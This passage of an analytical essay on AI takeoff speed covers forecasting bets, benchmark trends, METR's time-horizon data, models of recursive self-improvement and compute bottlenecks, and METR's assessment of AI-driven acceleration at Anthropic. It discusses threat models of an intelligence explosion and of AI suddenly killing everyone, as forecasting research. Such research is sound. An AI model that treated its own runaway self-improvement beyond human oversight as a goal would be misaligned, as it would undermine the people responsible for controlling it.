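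Both men had thought gold unlikely, so the result shows only that Yudkowsky's odds were better. Christiano had proposed measuring the difference in bits, where one bit means that one forecaster gave the outcome twice the probability that the other did:

credit to Yudkowsky for a gold = log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit

credit to Christiano for no gold = log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits

Someone who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. But Christiano warned that neither had thought carefully about the question and that it would be reasonable not to update much.

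He had also said in advance that a gold medal might lead him to raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", meaning a very abrupt one, from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. But his main claim was that progress is usually smooth where many people are working hard, and he didn't think the bet would test this, because few people had worked on proving theorems by computer.

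How the medal was won is mixed evidence on takeoff. Google's specialised system had scored 28 points the year before, enough for a silver medal, so the score rose by only seven points. But the 2025 systems were general language models working within the human time limits, and OpenAI's team said it had used new methods that few of its colleagues believed in.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that that year's problems were an unusually poor measure of progress. On a difficulty scale by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, the five problems that the new models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the one they failed to solve was rated 50. Google's silver medal system had already solved a problem rated 40. In Epoch AI's view, the new models were more reliable but did not clearly have any new ability. Epoch AI seems right about the difficulty of the problems,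 but it understates how much more useful a general model is than one built for contests.

Other forecasters had expected a gold medal even later. Their median date was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's Olympiad work, recalled that as a student in 2021 he had predicted AI would score 30% by July 2025 on MATH, a much easier set of competition problems, and had thought everyone else was too optimistic.

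Christiano did better on self-driving cars. In the same series of conversations with Yudkowsky, he gave Tesla a one-in-three chance of having full self-driving by 2024. If Tesla failed, he gave Waymo a 10% chance of operating in about half of the big American cities by then. Neither happened. Mathematics has the advantage of quick feedback, since a developer can test a model on thousands of problems in a day.

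### A tournament of forecasters

A bet between two people is a tiny sample, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. By the time of the analysis, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of those 38 were about AI tests, and the table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

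| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four surprises probably share a cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are weaker evidence than four independent misses. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. They expected machines to capture 0.32 or 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, depending on the group, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. That forecast depended on building machines at scale, whereas the AI questions were only about capability.

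Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. But many of the questions were about things that change slowly, so this doesn't show that the rule would have predicted the AI results.

The institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their views on long-term dangers, including those from AI. Their short-term record is therefore of little help in deciding whose forecasts of takeoff to trust.

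### Emergent abilities

Some AI abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, language models got almost no three-digit additions right until they reached a certain size, and then got many right.

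In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued that many of these jumps come from how the models are scored. If an answer counts only when every digit is correct, a model that gets most digits right scores zero. When the researchers gave credit for partly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly.

Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model with the same chance p of getting each step right completes the proof with probability p²⁰.

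| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The number of finished proofs would barely rise while the model's success rate on individual steps improved from 70% to 80%, and would then rise rapidly. Someone tracking the individual steps could have foreseen this, much as someone tracking the range of aeroplanes could have foreseen the jump in the Atlantic speed record.

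Partial credit was this kind of warning before the Olympiad gold. Epoch AI reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model Google had already released, fell well short of a medal on the 2025 problems. But with several attempts it solved one of the five problems that the gold-winning models solved and earned substantial credit on two others. The graders thought that fixing fairly minor gaps in its logic could bring a large improvement.

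Scoring doesn't explain every jump. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tests, even with smoother scoring, models did no better than guessing until their general skill at predicting text passed a certain point.

A smooth curve can also hide an important change. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that a small gain on a test can mean a huge gain in usefulness, or hardly any. For a task such as making scientific breakthroughs, even rare success would be transformative. A mathematician has no use for a proof with 19 correct steps out of 20, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one people care about. The smoother score, which counts correct steps, is better for forecasting when the all-or-nothing score will rise.

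### A new test and its settings

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports that this model scored 62.7% on the standard setup in September. By November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 70.3%.

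Some of the scores on this test depend heavily on the setup. The standard setup lets a model keep the notes it chooses to write during a game. Another also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with it. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a special setup. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI changed the settings.

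This can't explain the rise on the standard setup, which is extremely fast. But there was no trend before March to measure a leap against. The foundation designs each version of the test around things that AI still does badly, so early scores are likely to be low. A fast rise from there is evidence of rapid progress, but starting near zero makes it look more sudden than progress in general has been.

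### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, has a measure that covers a longer period. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. They then found each AI model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says that in the original data the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

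The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, 20 months later.

number of doublings = log₂(27) ≈ 4.75

time needed on the old trend = 4.75 × 7 ≈ 33 months

lead over the old trend = 33 − 20 = 13 months

This is a change in growth rate, since the horizon has doubled about every four months instead of every seven. By early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* had described growth as tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. It had not slowed by November 2026, when METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months still meant tenfold growth a year.

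The 13-month figure is approximate because METR changed the tasks. The November version has much longer and more open-ended tasks, and METR had already found in January that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes. At that point, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated how long the rest would take them.

The tasks with the longest horizons have results that are easy to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's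 figure and 41 times Google's.

A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so AI would close it in a year and a half at one doubling every 3.6 months. But Naam reports that the gap is widening because OpenAI's internal figure has grown more slowly than the extrapolations, so the real delay could be much longer.

The recent pace surprised even people known for expecting fast progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, some of whom wrote *AI 2027*, called the degree to which AI was speeding up AI research "very unexpected" and moved their forecasts earlier.

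### Why fast trends hardly ever show a leap

A lead of 13 months is far below AI Impacts' ten-year minimum. But as with the computing power used to train AI, hardly any advance could reach that minimum on a trend this fast. If a measure doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is

2^(120 ÷ 7) ≈ 145,000

If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, a jump equal to ten years of progress would take an AI overnight from one-hour tasks to tasks needing 145,000 hours, or more than 70 years of full-time work. If the length doubles every 3.6 months, a ten-year jump would multiply it by about ten billion.

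A jump of a given size represents fewer years of progress when the earlier trend was faster. The atomic bomb's 4,500-fold gain in power for a given weight equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate for explosives. On a measure that doubles every seven months, the same gain would equal about seven years of progress, so it would not appear on AI Impacts' list.

This makes it risky to apply the base rate from other technologies directly to AI. Large leaps were rare on measures that mostly improved slowly, and they will be even rarer on a fast measure because of how AI Impacts counts them. An absence of ten-year leaps in AI therefore gives little reason to expect that change will be gradual for the people who have to respond to it.

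If the time horizon jumped tomorrow from 27 hours to 2,000, about a year of full-time work, that would be a 74-fold gain, or 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would put AI 22 months ahead of the trend, and governments would face systems they had expected in autumn 2028. Reports of a jump would be more useful if they gave its size both as a multiple and in months, and compared the months with the time it takes to test a system or pass a law. Even a smooth trend would leave little time, since the same systems would arrive in 22 months without any jump.

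### The proofs of 2026

AI began to settle well-known open problems in mathematics within a year of the Olympiad golds. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane, as The Decoder reported. By late July, OpenAI had also credited GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks.

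On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes a July 2025 comment by Sheryl Hsu, who worked on OpenAI's Olympiad model, that she "wouldn't be surprised" if models were deriving new theorems by the next year. That came true, although she gave no probability and did not say how important the theorems would be.

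The mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not." An AI proved it 16 months later. Litt was describing what the evidence supported at the time, so the proof does not strictly refute his answer. He also thought it pretty likely that AI would overcome many or all of the obstacles to doing high-quality research during his career. Still, few readers would have taken his answer to mean that the proof might come the next year. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called it an open question whether skill at Olympiad problems would lead to useful research at all.

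Litt was cautious mainly because of how long research takes. Olympiad contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years, and one of his own papers had solved a problem he had been thinking about since 2017. The post's author replied that AI had progressed from problems that take top humans six seconds to ones that take a minute, then ten minutes, then a hundred, and that there was no obvious reason for this to stop. The author was right about the direction but gave no date.

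METR's trend would not have predicted the date either. Even in November 2026 its best figure was 27 hours, while mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. One reason for the difference is that METR reports what public models can do half the time, but an open problem only has to be solved once. When a computer can check each proof, researchers can let a model fail many times. To predict when a famous problem would be solved, a forecaster needed to know how often the best unreleased models solved hard problems after many attempts, which few people outside the companies could have known.

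## Self-improvement as a threshold in AI research

The main argument for a sudden takeoff also depends on what happens inside AI companies. Once AI does AI research, each improvement gives a company better AI researchers, which can make further improvements. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a still better machine. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

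Self-improvement might not lead to runaway growth in ability. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. However long this goes on, no machine will be more than about 21% better than the first. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) addressed this problem by asking how large a return an AI would get from putting its gains back into research.

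In a 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated how much warning weaker systems would give. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the effect. He pointed out that an hour before Chicago had a critical nuclear pile, it had an almost critical one, which produced little power. A near miss can indeed achieve very little, but Fermi's team had counted neutrons as the pile grew and knew roughly when it would become critical, so crossing the threshold did not surprise them.

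In 2025 the research group Forethought narrowed the question to software. Chip factories take years to build, but a company can run a better program on its existing chips immediately. Forethought's Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that, once AI had fully automated AI research, more than three years of progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

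### How the loop speeds up or slows down

Suppose AI systems do all of a company's research on a fixed stock of chips. Let software quality be a measure that doubles when those chips can do twice as much research. If each doubling of total research effort yields r doublings of quality, then, in suitable units,

software quality = (total research effort so far)^r

Each doubling of quality therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But after each doubling, the AI researchers also work twice as fast, so

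time for a doubling = time for the previous one × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next few go like this:

| Doubling | Months, r = 0.7 | Months, r = 1 | Months, r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 16.2 | 12 | 10.2 |
| Third | 21.7 | 12 | 8.7 |
| Fourth | 29.3 | 12 | 7.4 |
| Fifth | 39.4 | 12 | 6.3 |
| All five | 119 | 60 | 45 |

The threshold is r = 1. AI researchers get faster more quickly than the remaining problems get harder only if r is above 1. If r stayed at 1.3 forever, the doublings would shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 81 months. That can't happen, so either r must eventually fall or something else must run short.

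The model resembles Szilard's chain reaction, in which the multiplication factor k also has a threshold at 1, but the comparison fails in several ways. A chain reaction with k below 1 dies out, whereas research with r below 1 still makes progress, but more and more slowly. A company can also offset the slowdown by buying chips and hiring people. Finally, r may fall as researchers use up the easier ideas, while k describes the same physical process in every generation.

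The biggest difference between fission and AI self-improvement is in measurement. Within months of the discovery of fission, physicists had measured how many neutrons it released. They overestimated the number by about 40%, but this did not change their conclusion. An error of that size in an estimate of r could put the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. Physicists did not show that k itself could pass 1 until 1942, because a pile also loses neutrons, but they could test this directly by building piles.

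### Published estimates of r

Researchers infer r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. When both grow exponentially,

r = doubling time of research effort ÷ doubling time of software quality

If quality has doubled every 12 months and effort every 15, r is 15 ÷ 12 = 1.25, and the loop accelerates. But if the researchers missed some of the effort and it actually doubled every 11 months, r is 11 ÷ 12, or about 0.92, and the loop slows down. Effort is hard to measure because staff numbers don't show how good the staff were or how much computing power they used.

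*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. All are above the threshold, but they imply different speeds, with each doubling taking 11% less time than the last at 1.2 and 28% less at 1.9. Forethought's 2025 modelling allowed for a much wider range, from 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4, each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the one before.

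*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes that diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an explosion, but cautions that the data are limited and the models simplified. This caution matters more than usual because the historical data describe people doing research with a growing supply of chips, but forecasters are applying them to AI doing research with a fixed supply. The central estimates make it reasonable to guess that r is above 1, but they are much weaker evidence than the neutron counts of 1939 were.

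### Whether scarce computing power caps the effect

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use computing power. If a company had a million tireless AI researchers and no more chips than before, most of them might spend their time waiting for results. Economists describe this with a formula for the research that a company gets from computing power C and labour L:

research = (½ × C^p + ½ × L^p)^(1/p)

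The number p sets how easily labour can replace computing power. Economists usually quote it as the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 ÷ (1 − p). Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements, so a shortage of either holds back the whole. With the amount of computing power fixed, the formula gives:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research with 10 times the labour | Research with 100 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
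|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | None |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 times | 30 times | None |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even perfect AI researchers would only double the pace, whatever the value of r in the simpler model.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The two were substitutes in their baseline model, but complements in a model that accounted for the size of the leading AI models. If ideas must be tested at full scale to be trusted, a company that doubles both its computing power and the size of its models can run no more useful experiments than before.

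So the answer depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. The data can't settle this, partly because there is so little of it. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and DeepSeek in 2023, so the four companies had fewer than 30 years of history between them. The companies also added people and chips at the same time throughout that history, so it contains little evidence about what happens when only labour grows.

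Experiments are only one possible bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds the computing power needed to run AI researchers, the computing power needed to train new models, and human labour for whatever AI can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on human labour. In its model, better technology lets a company get more AI research from each chip and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Extra AI labour is of limited use while people must still do some of the tasks, because the tasks are complements. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, so it can't show that the loop would overcome them.

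### Research speed inside the companies

Many of the figures that AI companies publish describe research activity. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as between 2021 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and the unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is a large gain, but the task has a clear score, and AI does best on tasks of that kind.

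Workers' own estimates of AI's effect on their work are unreliable. In an early 2025 trial by METR, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI, and they overestimated its effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points (METR, 2026). In a survey of AI users that METR published in May 2026, its own employees gave lower estimates of AI's value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

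Later tools seem to have helped more. METR (2026) estimated in February that developers from the original trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. The true gain could be much larger, since the experiment lacked some of the developers and tasks that AI might have helped most.

OpenAI set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that month that the company had reached it. OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

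The success depends on OpenAI's own measurements. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failing 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. So the intern can do some jobs that take days but still needs help with about half of those that take a few hours. OpenAI also warned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its researchers' output of code and experiments.

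Independent tests also show uneven ability. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that AI models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation. But the models did badly at designing new evaluations, a part of research that lacks the checkable answers of coding and optimisation.

### METR's study of Anthropic

A better measure of self-improvement is how fast a company's models improve. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR tracked an index that combines models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

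Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

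Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, and METR was open about what it couldn't publish. The study is still the best evidence available, but its conclusion about the cause of the acceleration amounts to informed opinion.

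Anthropic's safety policy has a warning threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company reaches it if progress is, or soon will be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic wrote in the public version of its Risk Report that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

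That threshold is a speed, so it differs from r = 1. A company with r = 0.7 could double its pace once by giving every researcher a much better assistant, but the pace would then decline as ideas got harder to find.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks its result implies a far larger effect on researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that better software is only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training. To double overall progress, software would have to improve about two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so

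gain in labour = (2 to 3)² = 4 to 9 times

The gain would also have to keep growing, because faster progress uses up ideas faster. Cotra therefore settles on a gain of about tenfold, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic's staff informally report. She argues that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Her estimate is far above what other close observers expected. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged even a fourfold gain very unlikely at the time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. But the tenfold figure is an inference, and it depends heavily on how Anthropic was using its computing power.

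Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. This is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's in which

software progress = labour^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45

If labour and computing power grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives

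0.55 × 0.80 = 44%

which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI caused less than half of the acceleration. With extra computing power doing the rest, researchers would also need a much smaller boost than Cotra's tenfold to explain the same progress.

Tadepalli argues from Anthropic's incentives, so Anthropic's actual spending on experiments would be a better test of his claim. But if he is right, the self-improvement loop depends partly on buying chips. Each round then requires money, factories and electricity, which take much longer to get than a new program. Governments could then also slow the loop by limiting the computing power that companies use for research.

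### Google DeepMind's two statements

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

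The two statements can both be true. If each advance is harder than the last, a company may need more and more help from AI just to stay on its old trend, and that help would be a major factor without causing acceleration. Kavukcuoglu gave no figure that could show acceleration. The newspaper also links self-improvement to Google's faster launch schedule, but more frequent launches can look like faster progress even when the underlying trend is unchanged. One of Epoch AI's methods for testing whether AI progress has accelerated corrects for the timing of releases for this reason.

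Google and Anthropic may differ in how much they benefit from AI. They may also measure progress differently, and METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Until companies publish comparable figures, the disagreement is a reason not to treat Anthropic's doubling as typical of the industry.

### What would show that AI had crossed the threshold

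Self-improvement looks more like fusion than like any of the other historical cases. The threshold can be defined exactly, but it depends on quantities that nobody can measure well while still far from it. In fusion the unknown was how well a reactor-sized plasma would hold its heat, while in AI the unknowns are r, how far labour can replace computing power, and how much of the research only people can do. Human researchers show that ordinary matter can do AI research, but their existence is no guide to whether r is above 1 when the supply of chips is fixed.

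One advantage of the argument over the early case for fusion is quick feedback. Companies constantly test new models and have already automated part of the work, so they are approaching the threshold in months, whereas fusion researchers took decades. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version, as Mowshowitz points out. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

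At the Chicago pile, Fermi's team pulled out a control rod in steps. While k, the average number of new fissions each fission caused, was below 1, the neutron count rose after each step and then levelled off. When k passed 1, the count kept rising with the rod held still. The equivalent sign of a threshold in AI would be progress that keeps speeding up through several doublings while a company's staff and research computing power stay the same, or after analysts adjust for their growth.

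Nobody has published such a result. METR's figures cover only one year, during which Anthropic was expanding, and one doubling of pace could be the start of a compounding process or a rise that will level off. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still see one step up, at Mythos, with no other change in the rate. The case for continuing acceleration is stronger when the data include unreleased models. A company could make the test much clearer by publishing how much computing power it uses for experiments each year, alongside its capability index.

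Even a clear crossing need not produce a leap. At METR's central estimate, Anthropic made 1.9 years of progress in one year, which puts it

1.9 − 1 = 0.9 years ahead

of its old trend. In the model with r at 1.3, five doublings take 45 months instead of the 60 that the old rate would need, a lead of only 15 months. Someone checking the record after each doubling would see a change of growth rate and no jump.

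Any jump would come later. With r still at 1.3, the first 16 doublings take about 75 months, and all the later ones fit into the next six. After the first 16, the software would be about 65,000 times better than at the start, far outside the range of the data used to estimate r. Long before that, companies might have to wait for chips or for training runs to finish, in which case the acceleration would end without a jump.

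## Other arguments for a sudden or a gradual AI takeoff

Whether AI speeds up its own research does not by itself determine whether a takeoff would be sudden or gradual. The other arguments draw on evolution, past inventions and the slow spread of new technology. Most resemble arguments made about flight, nuclear energy or other earlier technologies.

### From apes to humans

Chimpanzees and humans share about 95% of their DNA, but only humans build nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky takes this as a hint that general intelligence has a threshold, beyond which a small change in a brain's design makes it vastly more useful. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, but only the second step changed the world.

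Alexander also translates the step into AI's timescale. If the 500 million years since the Cambrian period correspond to the 67 years of AI research from 1955 to 2022, then the seven million years between chimpanzee-like ancestors and humans correspond to

7 ÷ 500 × 67 ≈ 0.9 years

He rightly calls the comparison very forced. If we count from the first life, about 3.7 billion years ago, the answer falls to less than seven weeks.

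Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about what human evolution implies for AI. Christiano replies that evolution was selecting for survival and reproduction, not for science, and that a trait that isn't being selected for can change abruptly once it starts to matter. AI companies work directly on making AI useful, so he expects its usefulness to grow more smoothly. Yudkowsky answers that brains selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals turned out to be capable of nuclear physics. He concludes that a small change to a much narrower design can produce one that general, and that AI researchers might make such a change too.

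The closest historical parallel is a leap in a single feature, such as the altitude that the Paris Gun's shells reached. Leaps were common in features that engineers had neglected and rare in overall performance, which favours Christiano's view. The history of language models also favours it, because they could do a little of almost everything, mostly badly, for years before they could do much of it well. Human evolution shows that a steep step is possible, but one example can't show how common such steps are.

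### A missing insight

A takeoff could also be sudden if researchers already have far more computing power than a good method would need. Whoever found the method could then jump ahead without waiting for new chips. Yudkowsky points out that the Wright brothers did not succeed by enlarging a plane that couldn't fly.

But flight is a poor example of such a jump. Engines light enough for flight existed by 1894, and when the Wrights solved the problem of control nine years later, their first powered flight lasted 12 seconds. AlphaFold 2 is a better example, because DeepMind redesigned the program and trained it in a few weeks on a modest amount of hardware. Even so, it was only 2.6 years ahead of the earlier trend, on one reasonable reading of that trend.

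Because computing power grows so fast, even a method that made existing chips 1,000 times as useful would equal only about five years of that growth. A jump of that size would be too small for AI Impacts' list but could still be very dangerous. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind concedes that it would very likely overlook a major problem if AI went in one step from chatbots to making all human work obsolete.

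In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued over a small real case, a program called EfficientZero that learned Atari games from about two hours of play. By one estimate, its predecessor would have needed four times as much. Yudkowsky thought this might falsify Christiano's view. Christiano replied that earlier programs had improved by factors of perhaps four and two in successive years, and that few people were working on the problem. He expects transformative AI to come from a much more crowded field. Yudkowsky answered that DeepMind had neglected this line of research for two years, and that people might also neglect the one that matters most.

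Language models, which became the main line of AI research, offer some support for both views. Progress came from a field with heavy investment, as Christiano expected. But by his estimate, language modelling in 2021 was 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the semiconductor industry, so the field was not very crowded shortly before it grew rapidly.

### The destination and the path

Yudkowsky also holds that it is easier to predict where AI will end up than how it will get there. A forecaster might be confident that machines will far surpass people without knowing which company will build them, how or when. Langley's 1897 forecast fits this pattern, since he was right that people would fly but wrong about his own machine. Futurists have generally predicted what is feasible better than when it will happen. But outcomes can also be hard to predict, as Kahn and Wiener's forecasts of a hundred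 innovations show.

Suddenness is a feature of the path, so someone who finds the path hard to predict should also be unsure how abrupt the arrival will be. Yudkowsky can reply that the nature of general intelligence implies a threshold, but then he needs evidence for the threshold. His view also gives observers little to check in advance. He told Christiano that he mainly expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. Years of ordinary growth would be consistent with that expectation, but equally consistent with AI never mattering much.

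### What birds could date

*Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* uses flight to dispute a common argument that advanced AI is far off because the human brain is complex, mysterious and efficient, and so must be hard to match. Its author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who also worked on AI Impacts' study of leaps. He argues that evolution usually produces complex, efficient designs, even where a simple, wasteful one would serve human purposes almost as well. To fly, the Wright brothers did not have to match birds' efficiency or copy their wings.

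Kokotajlo is right about that, and the New York Times made the same mistake in 1903 when it estimated how hard it would be to build a flying machine from the time evolution took to make a bird. He also offers weak evidence for a milestone, which is a neural network about as large as a human brain with about a lifetime's worth of training.

Flight had a comparable milestone. By Chanute's figures, the lightest steam engines overtook birds in power per pound between 1890 and 1894, and the Wrights flew about a decade later.

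An existence proof can suggest a rough date for a technology when it provides a number that engineers are steadily approaching. The Sun provided no such number for fusion reactors, because it confines its fuel by gravity. Bird muscle gave no indication of how long it would take to solve the problem of controlling an aircraft. Researchers disagree about how much computing power would match the brain's, but even a thousandfold error in that estimate would equal only about five years of growth in computing power. Problems that more computing power can't solve could cause a much longer delay.

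### A slightly worse version first

Christiano's main argument for gradual progress is that someone usually builds a slightly worse version of a technology first. If that version is easier to build and almost as useful, it will have large effects before the better one exists. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives guns as an example. Early guns were worse than crossbows. The fifteenth-century arquebus hit harder but was slower and less accurate, and muskets and rifles came later.

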